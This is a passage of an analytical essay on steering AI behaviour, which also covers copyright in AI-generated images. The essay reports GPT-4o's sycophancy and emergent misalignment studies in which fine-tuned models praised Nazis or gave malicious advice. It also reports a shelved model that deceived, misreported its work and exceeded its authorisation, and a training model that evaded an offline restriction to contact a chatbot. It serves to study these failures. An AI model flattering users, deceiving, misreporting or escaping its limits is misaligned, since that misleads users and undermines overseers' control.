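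This may also explain why OpenAI missed the problem in testing. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. If three changes each had the same effect as adding 10 points to the weight on feedback, the flattering answer would come out ahead of the frank one only if all three were combined.

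OpenAI then ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the combined model's results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and didn't specifically flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

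OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh all the favourable numbers. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

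The A/B test was probably right that users liked the model, since flattery is easy to like. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had just added to training, so it was a poor way to find out that this feedback rewarded the wrong thing. A test can make up for poor foresight only if it measures something closer to the designer's real aim than the training target does. The experts' vague unease was better evidence on this point because it didn't depend on user feedback.

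OpenAI could have foreseen that the update might make GPT-4o sycophantic, though not what the model would tell any particular user. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not used this work to create a test that could block a release. That failure was avoidable, though less serious than ignoring complaints for years, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of noticing the harm. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good.

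### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The developers knew about the danger of sycophancy but failed to measure it. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, described a side effect of training that hardly anybody had thought of.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and receives code with a security flaw that neither the user nor the answer mentions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers wanted to know whether a model could describe its own habits, so they asked this one to rate itself. It gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values 40. These ratings led them to look for wider effects by asking it harmless questions unrelated to programming.

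After the extra training, GPT-4o wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis and suggested poisoning an annoying husband. It gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that were malicious or hostile to people, 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The better-known 20 per cent figure therefore partly reflects which questions the researchers picked. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

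They then changed the training data to find out what had caused it. Owain Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by the head of the group, summarises the comparisons:

- Training on secure code produced no misalignment.
- Training on insecure code that users had asked for, with a reason such as a computer security class, produced basically none.
- Training a model to accept harmful requests, known as jailbreaking, produced a different pattern. The insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

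The second comparison is the most useful for anyone who sets training targets. The code was still flawed and only the reason for writing it had changed, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared in these tests.

The effect also varied between models in ways that would have been hard to guess. The newer GPT-4.1 showed it more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often. GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless researchers asked for code. A developer who tested a training set on a small model could therefore conclude that it was harmless, then find that it produced the effect in a larger one.

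#### Did anyone see it coming?

Before publishing, the researchers surveyed other researchers who didn't know the results, according to a description by Evans that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Participants read a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

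Evans later called it a little survey, and rating a result as surprising isn't quite the same as predicting that it won't happen. But the survey probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, because participants had the right answer in front of them, while a developer preparing coding examples has no such list. She may be almost certain, correctly, that the model will learn to write flawed code, without ever asking what it will say about dinner guests. The probability p in the expected-steering formula applies only to effects somebody has thought to predict.

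#### Harmful lessons and merely odd ones

Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of training data, often at higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports, asking each model 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the finance model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

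A developer may not be able to prevent misalignment just by removing harmful examples from the training data. *Position* (2026), whose full title includes a call for stronger evidence in research of this kind, describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on tastes in art and similar subjects, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) met the paper's definition of misalignment. After training on toilet humour and similar preferences, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5 per cent). An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately insecure code.

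These results suggest that some of what researchers measure isn't learned malice. Each model wrote 1,200 answers, so nearly a quarter of the first model's were too incoherent to count, and training that disrupts a model this badly may produce nasty answers through the disruption itself. But disruption alone probably doesn't explain the effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) also reports misalignment after training a model to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes, with similar questions, didn't produce it. Either way, a developer can't rely on deleting the harmful examples to prevent misalignment.

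### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans offers a partial explanation. A language model learns from its original training data to imitate many kinds of writer, and companies then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. When new examples show the assistant slipping flaws into people's code, training can fit them by making the assistant either good in every respect except its code or generally malicious.

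A generally malicious character and one that is malicious only about code would both write the flawed code, so the examples don't favour either. Suppose the model's earlier training gave the generally malicious character a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10,000. If both fit the new examples equally well, the generally malicious character remains ten times as likely. None of the examples shows the assistant behaving well on another subject, which would be evidence against the generally malicious character.

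Real models don't simply switch to the likelier character, since even the insecure-code model usually gave normal answers. Evans admits that nobody has a full explanation, but his account fits the computer security class example, because a helpful assistant would also give flawed code to a student who asked for it.

The same process can occur when the training data seems harmless. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes a model that his group trained on about 200 examples to use nineteenth-century bird names that people have since dropped. The model began to answer as if it were living in that century. It might name the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and it expressed the period's opinions about women. The researchers discovered this effect by accident, and it occurs in only some models.

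A museum might train a model on the same bird names for good reasons. Its choice of names would also change the model's answers about women, though nobody at the museum had raised the subject. If a visitor complained, the museum could truthfully say "we only taught it about birds", and that would be a reasonable excuse the first time. It would be a poor excuse for a company that had read about these experiments and launched the model without testing it on other subjects.

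Companies' own training has produced such effects too. Evans says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model in a setting close to its normal coding practice, where some tasks allowed it to cheat. The model learned to cheat and also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. Anthropic was deliberately studying that risk, but Evans adds that some of its internal models became somewhat misaligned without anyone intending it. The company had trained those models to comply with every request so that it could measure their dangerous abilities.

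### Predicting what a model will learn

Developers can foresee some of these effects by examining the training data for signs of what a model will pick up. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, describes one method. The researchers had a model produce pairs of answers, one that showed a trait such as sycophancy and one that didn't. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a direction inside the model that corresponds to more or less of the trait. Evans, who worked on the paper, compares this direction to a knob, but warns that having one isn't the same as understanding how the model represents something as complicated as evil.

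Developers can also use the direction to forecast how training will change a model. For each question in a proposed training set, they measure how strongly the example answer and the model's own answer each point towards the trait. If the example scores 3.0 for sycophancy and the model's answer scores 1.0, the difference of 2.0 suggests that imitating the example would push the model towards flattery. Chen and colleagues found that the average difference across a dataset predicted well how much the trait would increase after fine-tuning. The method also caught some problematic examples that another language model had missed when screening the text.

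This lets the developer foresee an aggregate effect before training begins. A similar check might have helped with GPT-4o, since OpenAI could have tested whether answers with a thumbs-up were more sycophantic than those with a thumbs-down. However, Chen and colleagues tested the method on fairly small models and only a few traits. It also requires the developer to name the trait first, and even a developer who thought to check for sycophancy would be unlikely to check whether the model would behave as if it were in the nineteenth century.

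#### The same answers in another frame

Developers can also change what a model learns without changing the answers it learns from. Tan and colleagues tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers train the model with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait and remove the instruction after training.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

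They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that caused emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This greatly reduced the misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The instruction's content mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them failed.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches this mathematically, in what it presents as a rough approximation. Suppose a trait runs from 0 to 1, the model normally shows it at 0.1, and the training data rewards 0.9. Ordinary training has to raise the trait by 0.8. If an instruction already brings it to 0.8, training adds only another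 0.1. If that increase carries over fully when the instruction is removed, the model ends up at 0.2 instead of 0.9.

This explains the result with the computer security class, where the user's request had the same effect as the instruction. It also shows that people who choose only a framing can have a great deal of influence. Someone who adds one sentence to every example, without changing any of the answers, can largely determine whether the model's character changes broadly.

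She may have less control than her tests suggest. Evans said in 2026 that inoculation can leave the misalignment in place but confine it to situations that resemble the original training, as can mixing in harmless data or retraining on good examples afterwards. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that were mostly normal, except that those with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. Afterwards the model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

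A developer who asked that model a hundred ordinary questions might well have approved it. In one way this is worse than a model that misbehaves openly, because its average performance looks excellent while people who work at sea get terrible advice. Testing on a much wider range of subjects would help, and Evans thinks it might at least raise suspicions, but someone would still have to think of asking about boats.

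### Where written principles run out

A developer's written specification of what a model should do may not prevent these surprises, because its words may conflict or leave cases open, as in Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in the park. Training then determines how the model behaves in those cases.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that would force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising his board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Writing it as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice.

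Twelve models from four companies responded to more than 300,000 of these scenarios, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

The scenarios were meant to be hard, so those numbers don't describe ordinary use. Models from different companies also follow different principles, so disagreement between them is likely. A more informative comparison checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which all five were supposed to follow. Three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged the answers. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers in 1.1 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other.

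If five different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found several kinds of fault when they read the cases:

- Some principles contradicted each other. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could be for research or for harm, complying breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other.
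- Some principles were ambiguous. Models are supposed to take an objective point of view, but it isn't clear what that means for a question about charging poorer regions lower prices.
- Some passages were too coarse. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing, but the judges passed all the answers.

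The judges often disagreed with each other too. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge saw no falsehood in it, while another thought leaving out established theories was inaccurate. On average, two judges gave the same verdict about 72 per cent of the time. Judges who flagged answers as often as these did would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time by chance, so using the text of the Model Spec, they closed only about two-fifths of the gap between chance and full agreement.

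Developers use language models as judges to produce reward signals. If two judges apply a principle differently, the choice of judge becomes another parameter, perhaps one that nobody considered carefully. This is a problem for OpenAI's control over its models.

The models' choices still followed patterns where the principles gave little guidance. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency. A company's training can therefore give its models a recognisable character in cases its developers never considered. This is some evidence of aggregate influence, but it doesn't show that the company intended that character.

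### Reasons instead of rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The constitution mostly explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

Anthropic's first argument against relying on rules is that they often fail to anticipate every situation. Its second is about how models generalise. Suppose training teaches a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Beyond the few unhelpful referrals the company might expect, Anthropic worries that the model would also learn that it is the sort of assistant that cares more about covering itself than about helping the person in front of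 it. A rule that does little harm in emotional conversations could therefore make the model behave worse on many other topics.

As with the insecure code, the model generalised from the apparent reason for the behaviour. If Anthropic is right, developers should consider the motive an example suggests as well as the answer it contains. Explaining the reason for a rule may work a little like mentioning a computer security class.

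The constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent than judgement, that it is easier to tell when a model has broken one, and that they are harder for users to argue a model out of. A developer who writes "never recommend a specific dose" can test for doses, but if the developer asks for the care a good doctor would show, somebody has to decide, case by case, whether the model has shown it. The disagreement among Zhang and colleagues' judges suggests how unreliable these decisions can be.

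Human interpreters who soften a general law can also correct one another. If one judge misreads a statute, other judges may read it correctly, and a higher court can overrule her. A single model answers millions of people, so its misreading applies to all of them at once. The model learned how to interpret from the same training whose gaps it is supposed to fill. Giving it reasons can extend its developers' aims to cases they didn't foresee, but only if it has learned those aims and not something close to them, which has to be tested.

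### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was supposed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even where this could be unsafe.

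OpenAI wanted the model to give up less often when a task became hard, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had improved on this "model laziness". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and such behaviour may well be connected. An assistant that can't open a file might stop and ask, or it might look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing the task discourages stopping to ask, and looking for another way in sometimes breaks a rule. OpenAI hasn't said that this is what happened.

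OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 on favourable numbers, despite a vague warning. But in 2026 it cancelled a major release after this model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI may not have been able to predict what its training would produce, but it measured the result and could still decide not to release it. That gave it control over what reached the public, at least for the faults its tests covered, though a fault like the maritime advice could still get through.

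Tests before release also come too late for anything that goes wrong during training. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be working offline got around the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

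That month OpenAI also proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries and normally concern deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development too, including training and fine-tuning.

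A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a finished product, because the model doesn't exist yet and the company can't test it. The experiments with insecure code also suggest that the company shouldn't put much trust in its predictions of what the model will learn. It would have to rely mainly on bounds, like a commander who limits where a weapon may search. For example, it could show that the computers have no route to the internet, that a monitor catches most attempts to find one, and that somebody can stop the run quickly.

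Such an argument can be specific enough to check. If an alert takes 15 minutes and stopping the run takes another two and a half hours, the company has to explain why nothing seriously harmful could happen in that time. It could start by having a weaker model try to cause such harm. It would have to repeat the exercise as training goes on, since a limit that holds at the start of a run may not hold for the more capable model at the end.

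## Copyright in AI images: instructions without a foreseen result

People who make images with AI models also set parameters. They type a description, called a prompt, perhaps adjust a few settings, and get an image. If the law counts the user as the image's author, she can stop other people from copying it. Copyright officials and judges have therefore had to decide whether someone who chose the instructions but couldn't foresee the result controlled it enough to be its author.

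They have disagreed, partly because "control" can refer to several things. She might have predicted the picture, given instructions that ruled out most other pictures, or looked at what the model produced and then kept, rejected or altered it. A person can do any one of these without the others.

### Why prompts weren't enough

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to be authors, at least with the technology generally available at the time. Copyright covers expression, such as the particular lines and colours of a picture, but not the idea behind it. The Office thinks a prompt conveys an idea and the AI system mostly determines how the picture expresses it.

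American courts already had rules for deciding whether someone who has others carry out their ideas is an author. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. But a man who directed a printing firm in detail as it combined a set of maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified. The Copyright Office thinks people who use image generators leave far more of the result unspecified than he did.

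To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of requests about lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wooden setting. The prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mentioned the human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

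The Office reasonably treats this variation as further evidence that users lack control, but users can lack control even without it. Some systems let users fix the *seed*, a number that sets the starting point for generating an image. In Midjourney, a popular image generator, the same prompt with the same seed gives nearly the same picture every time. A user who has seen the picture once can predict the next one almost perfectly, but she still hasn't chosen the cat's breed.

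The U.S. Copyright Office says the issue is how much control a person has, not how predictable the outcome is. Some commenters had argued that copyright can cover Jackson Pollock's paintings even though he didn't control where his paint would hit the canvas. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out these choices. It gave a similar answer about nature photographers who set up a stationary camera and wait. They can't control when an animal steps into the frame, but they choose the angle, location, speed and exposure.

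This photographer doesn't know what will appear in front of the camera, much as Congress didn't know which cases would arise when it set the crack thresholds. The person who types a prompt doesn't know what the machine will do with her instructions. The Copyright Office doesn't use the terms "ignorance of cases" and "ignorance of the mapping," but its answers fit them well. It readily excuses the first and is much stricter about the second.

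### Jason Allen's 624 attempts

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney. He applied to register the copyright that September without mentioning AI. The Copyright Office learned about it from news coverage and asked him how he had made the picture.

Allen's answer appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He had entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney gave him four candidate images, almost 2,500 in total. He picked one, had Midjourney generate variations of it and picked again. Then he corrected flaws in Photoshop and used other software to raise the resolution. He described his kinds of prompt but wouldn't reveal the wording, because that could be like explaining a magic trick.

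The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He declined, so it refused the application and upheld the refusal twice when he asked it to reconsider. He sued in September 2024.

Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was a portrait's author even though a machine had recorded it. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that this photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and that Allen describes nothing equivalent in his prompts.

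Allen also argues that the law has long protected lucky accidents. He cites a 1951 case about engravers who copied old paintings, in which the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the change as his own. The Office answers that the engraver would be adopting his own slip, while Allen wants to adopt what Midjourney produced. Allen concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

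His persistence doesn't help him either, because American copyright law protects originality, not effort. The Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, and says there is no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one.

That may be true of Midjourney, but it overlooks what Allen could learn from his failures. If his revisions raised the chance of an acceptable image from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, they influenced the result. Allen kept his prompts secret, so the Office couldn't check whether his revisions had this effect.

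Allen could have steered the result even without learning anything. Suppose each image independently had a 1 in 500 chance of satisfying him. His chance of finding one he liked would be 0.8 per cent with four images and 99.3 per cent with 2,496. If control means being able to bring an outcome closer to one's aims, Allen had a lot of it through patience and good taste, no matter how little he could foresee.

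The U.S. Copyright Office uses "control" in a narrower sense, to mean determining the details of the picture. The law professor Daniel Gervais, whom the Office quotes, imagines going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset. Even if he finds one that matches his idea exactly, he isn't its author. He has complete control over which painting he takes home but none over how the artist painted it. Allen falls somewhere between this buyer and a painter, because his prompts affected what Midjourney offered him, while the buyer's wishes didn't affect what was on the walls.

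Allen asked the court in August 2025 to decide the case without a trial, and the Office did the same in January 2026. Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*, described the case as still pending in late November. The Office argues that the judge should defer considerably to how it applied the law to this picture, so he might uphold the refusal without deciding how much control an author needs. It also argues that if it loses, the judge can only send the application back to be reconsidered.

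The Supreme Court hasn't answered the question either. In March 2026 it declined to hear a case brought by Stephen Thaler, but Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that the outcome therefore doesn't settle anything for people who use AI as a tool.

### A different answer in Beijing

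In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defendant had cropped the watermark from the picture, which showed a young woman, and used it without permission. CIPToday's *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023) reports that the court ordered a public apology and 500 yuan in compensation.

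The court based its decision on Li's instructions. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024), he selected more than 150 prompts, put them in order, set the parameters, and kept adjusting them until the picture matched his conception. The prompts were probably words and phrases within a few requests, because Quimbee's *Li v. Liu* says he generated only four images. The court still recognized him as an author, although the American office refused Allen registration after 624 rounds.

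A made-up example may explain how both decisions can seem sensible. Suppose a picture has 20 visible features with ten options each, and a detailed prompt settles 12 of them. Only one in a trillion of the possible pictures still fits the prompt, but that leaves 100 million. The Beijing court gave weight to how much Li had narrowed the possibilities, while the Copyright Office looks at what a prompt leaves open.

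Which of these matters more depends on what one wants to know. If the user cares only about the 12 features, any of the 100 million pictures would satisfy her, and she has complete control over what she cares about. But copyright in the whole picture would also cover the eight features she never thought about, which is a good reason for the Office to be stricter, or at least to protect only part of the picture.

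A commentary on the Chinese site ciplawyer.cn (2024) criticizes the Beijing decision, arguing that a user who lacks meaningful control over the nature of the outputs isn't their creator. Nobody appealed, so the judgment became final, but it doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

Some courts have required more from the person claiming copyright. In March 2025 a court in Changshu announced that it had protected an image of half a heart floating on water, which its maker had generated with Midjourney and then refined in Photoshop (Technology's Legal Edge, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright*, 2025). Later that month a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The woman who made the images had used a one-line prompt asking for a jelly texture and a cute pink butterfly shape (Technology's Legal Edge,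 *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025).

The Zhangjiagang court found too little human input in the chair images. PYMNTS reports that it also mentioned that the outputs were random and that nobody could reproduce the images exactly. The short prompt is a better reason for this finding than the lack of reproducibility. If the claimant had written down the seed, she could probably have reproduced the images almost exactly in court, but this wouldn't have shown that she had designed the chairs.

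In a later case, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim because the plaintiff, Zhou, had no records of how the image was made. National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence* says that Zhou offered only attempts, made during the lawsuit, to recreate it with the same software. The court wanted the original prompts or generation records, and evidence of Zhou's creative thinking.

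This rule will disadvantage people who didn't keep their notes, but records made at the time can show whether someone had a conception before she saw the result. Without them, anyone who likes a picture can say afterwards that it was what she had in mind. Allen, who didn't disclose his prompts, might also have had difficulty claiming copyright in Beijing.

Prompts can narrow the results considerably without being protected by copyright. In November 2025 a Shanghai court decided that copyright didn't cover six sets of Midjourney prompts, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026). China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that the plaintiff had found another account that entered identical prompts and got similar images. This suggests that the prompts determined much about the images, but the dispute was over the text, so the ruling doesn't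 establish who would have owned the images.

### Keeping what works and redoing the rest

Besides accepting or rejecting a finished image, a user can change part of it by *inpainting*, which means marking an area and having the model regenerate only that area. In Midjourney's demonstration, the user marks an area in a picture of a trail through a meadow and changes the prompt to ask for a stream. The model then generates new versions with a stream there.

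This gives her far more control than starting again each time. Suppose a picture has ten regions, and each attempt at a region has an independent 1 in 10 chance of getting it right. Regenerating the whole picture until all ten are right at once would take ten billion attempts on average. She would need only about 100 if she kept each region once it was right and redid the others one at a time. Maisy could have opened the safe in the same way if it had clicked whenever she got a digit right.

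In practice the regions aren't independent, since the light on a new stream may not match the light on the existing hills. But the arithmetic shows how someone who can't predict the result of any single attempt can still determine most of a picture.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts this, saying that tools of this kind, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual creative elements, and that copyright should cover the output if the user's choices are original enough. In 2025 it registered an image built by repeated selection and inpainting. According to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, the applicant was the creator of Invoke, an image generation tool, and the Office found enough human authorship in the image.

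The maker of such an image doesn't need to foresee what the model will put in each region, because he can look at the result and try again. Reviewing the result makes up for his lack of foresight, but only for the choices he actually makes. The Office applied the same principle to a comic book with Midjourney images, protecting the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. A person who arranges AI-generated pieces gets rights in the arrangement, but other people may still copy an individual piece.

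A user can also narrow the result with a picture of her own. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn mask with roses and a prompt asking for a realistic cyborg woman. The resulting picture kept the outline of the mask and the position of the nose, mouth and leaves, so the Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in it. Ankit Sahni had less success with a sunset photograph that he had software repaint in the style of van Gogh, because the Office thought the photograph wasn't clearly visible in the result. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) reports that he sued in May 2026.

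The distinction between prompting and editing may not last. In its brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office notes that some models released since early 2025 let users edit images step by step in plain English, and says that his case doesn't concern those models. "Make the cat grey and leave everything else alone" is a prompt, but if the model follows it reliably, the user controls the change much as they would with a paintbrush. The Office has said it may reach a different conclusion if users gain more control, but it also warns that systems that automatically rewrite prompts could reduce users' control.

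### Owning a picture and answering for it

A ruling about authorship doesn't settle who is to blame for what a system does. Copyright lets its owner stop other people from using something, which is a good reason to grant it sparingly. If anyone who typed "elephant at sunset" could claim every picture that resulted, she would come close to owning the idea. This concern doesn't apply to blame, because blaming someone doesn't stop other people from using anything.

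Suppose a woman asks an image generator for a realistic picture of her neighbour shoplifting, and posts it online. She may not be the author of the picture, because she didn't determine its angle, its lighting or the expression on his face. She is still to blame for the damage to his reputation, even though the same prompt could have produced a different shop.

Lawmakers can also grant someone ownership of a work for setting up the process that made it, without finding that she determined what came out. Britain's copyright statute of 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating them as the author. India and New Zealand have similar laws. It isn't clear how these rules apply to today's image generators.

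The comparison with officials also fails for a more practical reason. Allen could reject nearly 2,500 images without leaving anyone worse off. The people who ran Robodebt couldn't have tried 624 formulas on real recipients and kept the best one, because every bad formula would have resulted in demands for money from people who owed nothing. Officials can sometimes test their options in a simulation first, as the lung committee did when it compared weights. But such a test is only as reliable as the simulation, whereas Allen could see the actual picture he would exhibit.

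An artist can also inspect everything she publishes, but someone who sets a rule can usually inspect only a sample of its results. Suppose a benefits system gets 1 decision in 100 wrong. An official who checks 200 decisions before launch has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She can correct the errors she finds, but unless she finds their cause, the system will still make about 4,000 mistakes in its next 400,000 decisions. To have as much control as an artist has over a finished picture, she would have to review each decision before it took effect, which would be doing a caseworker's job instead of setting parameters.
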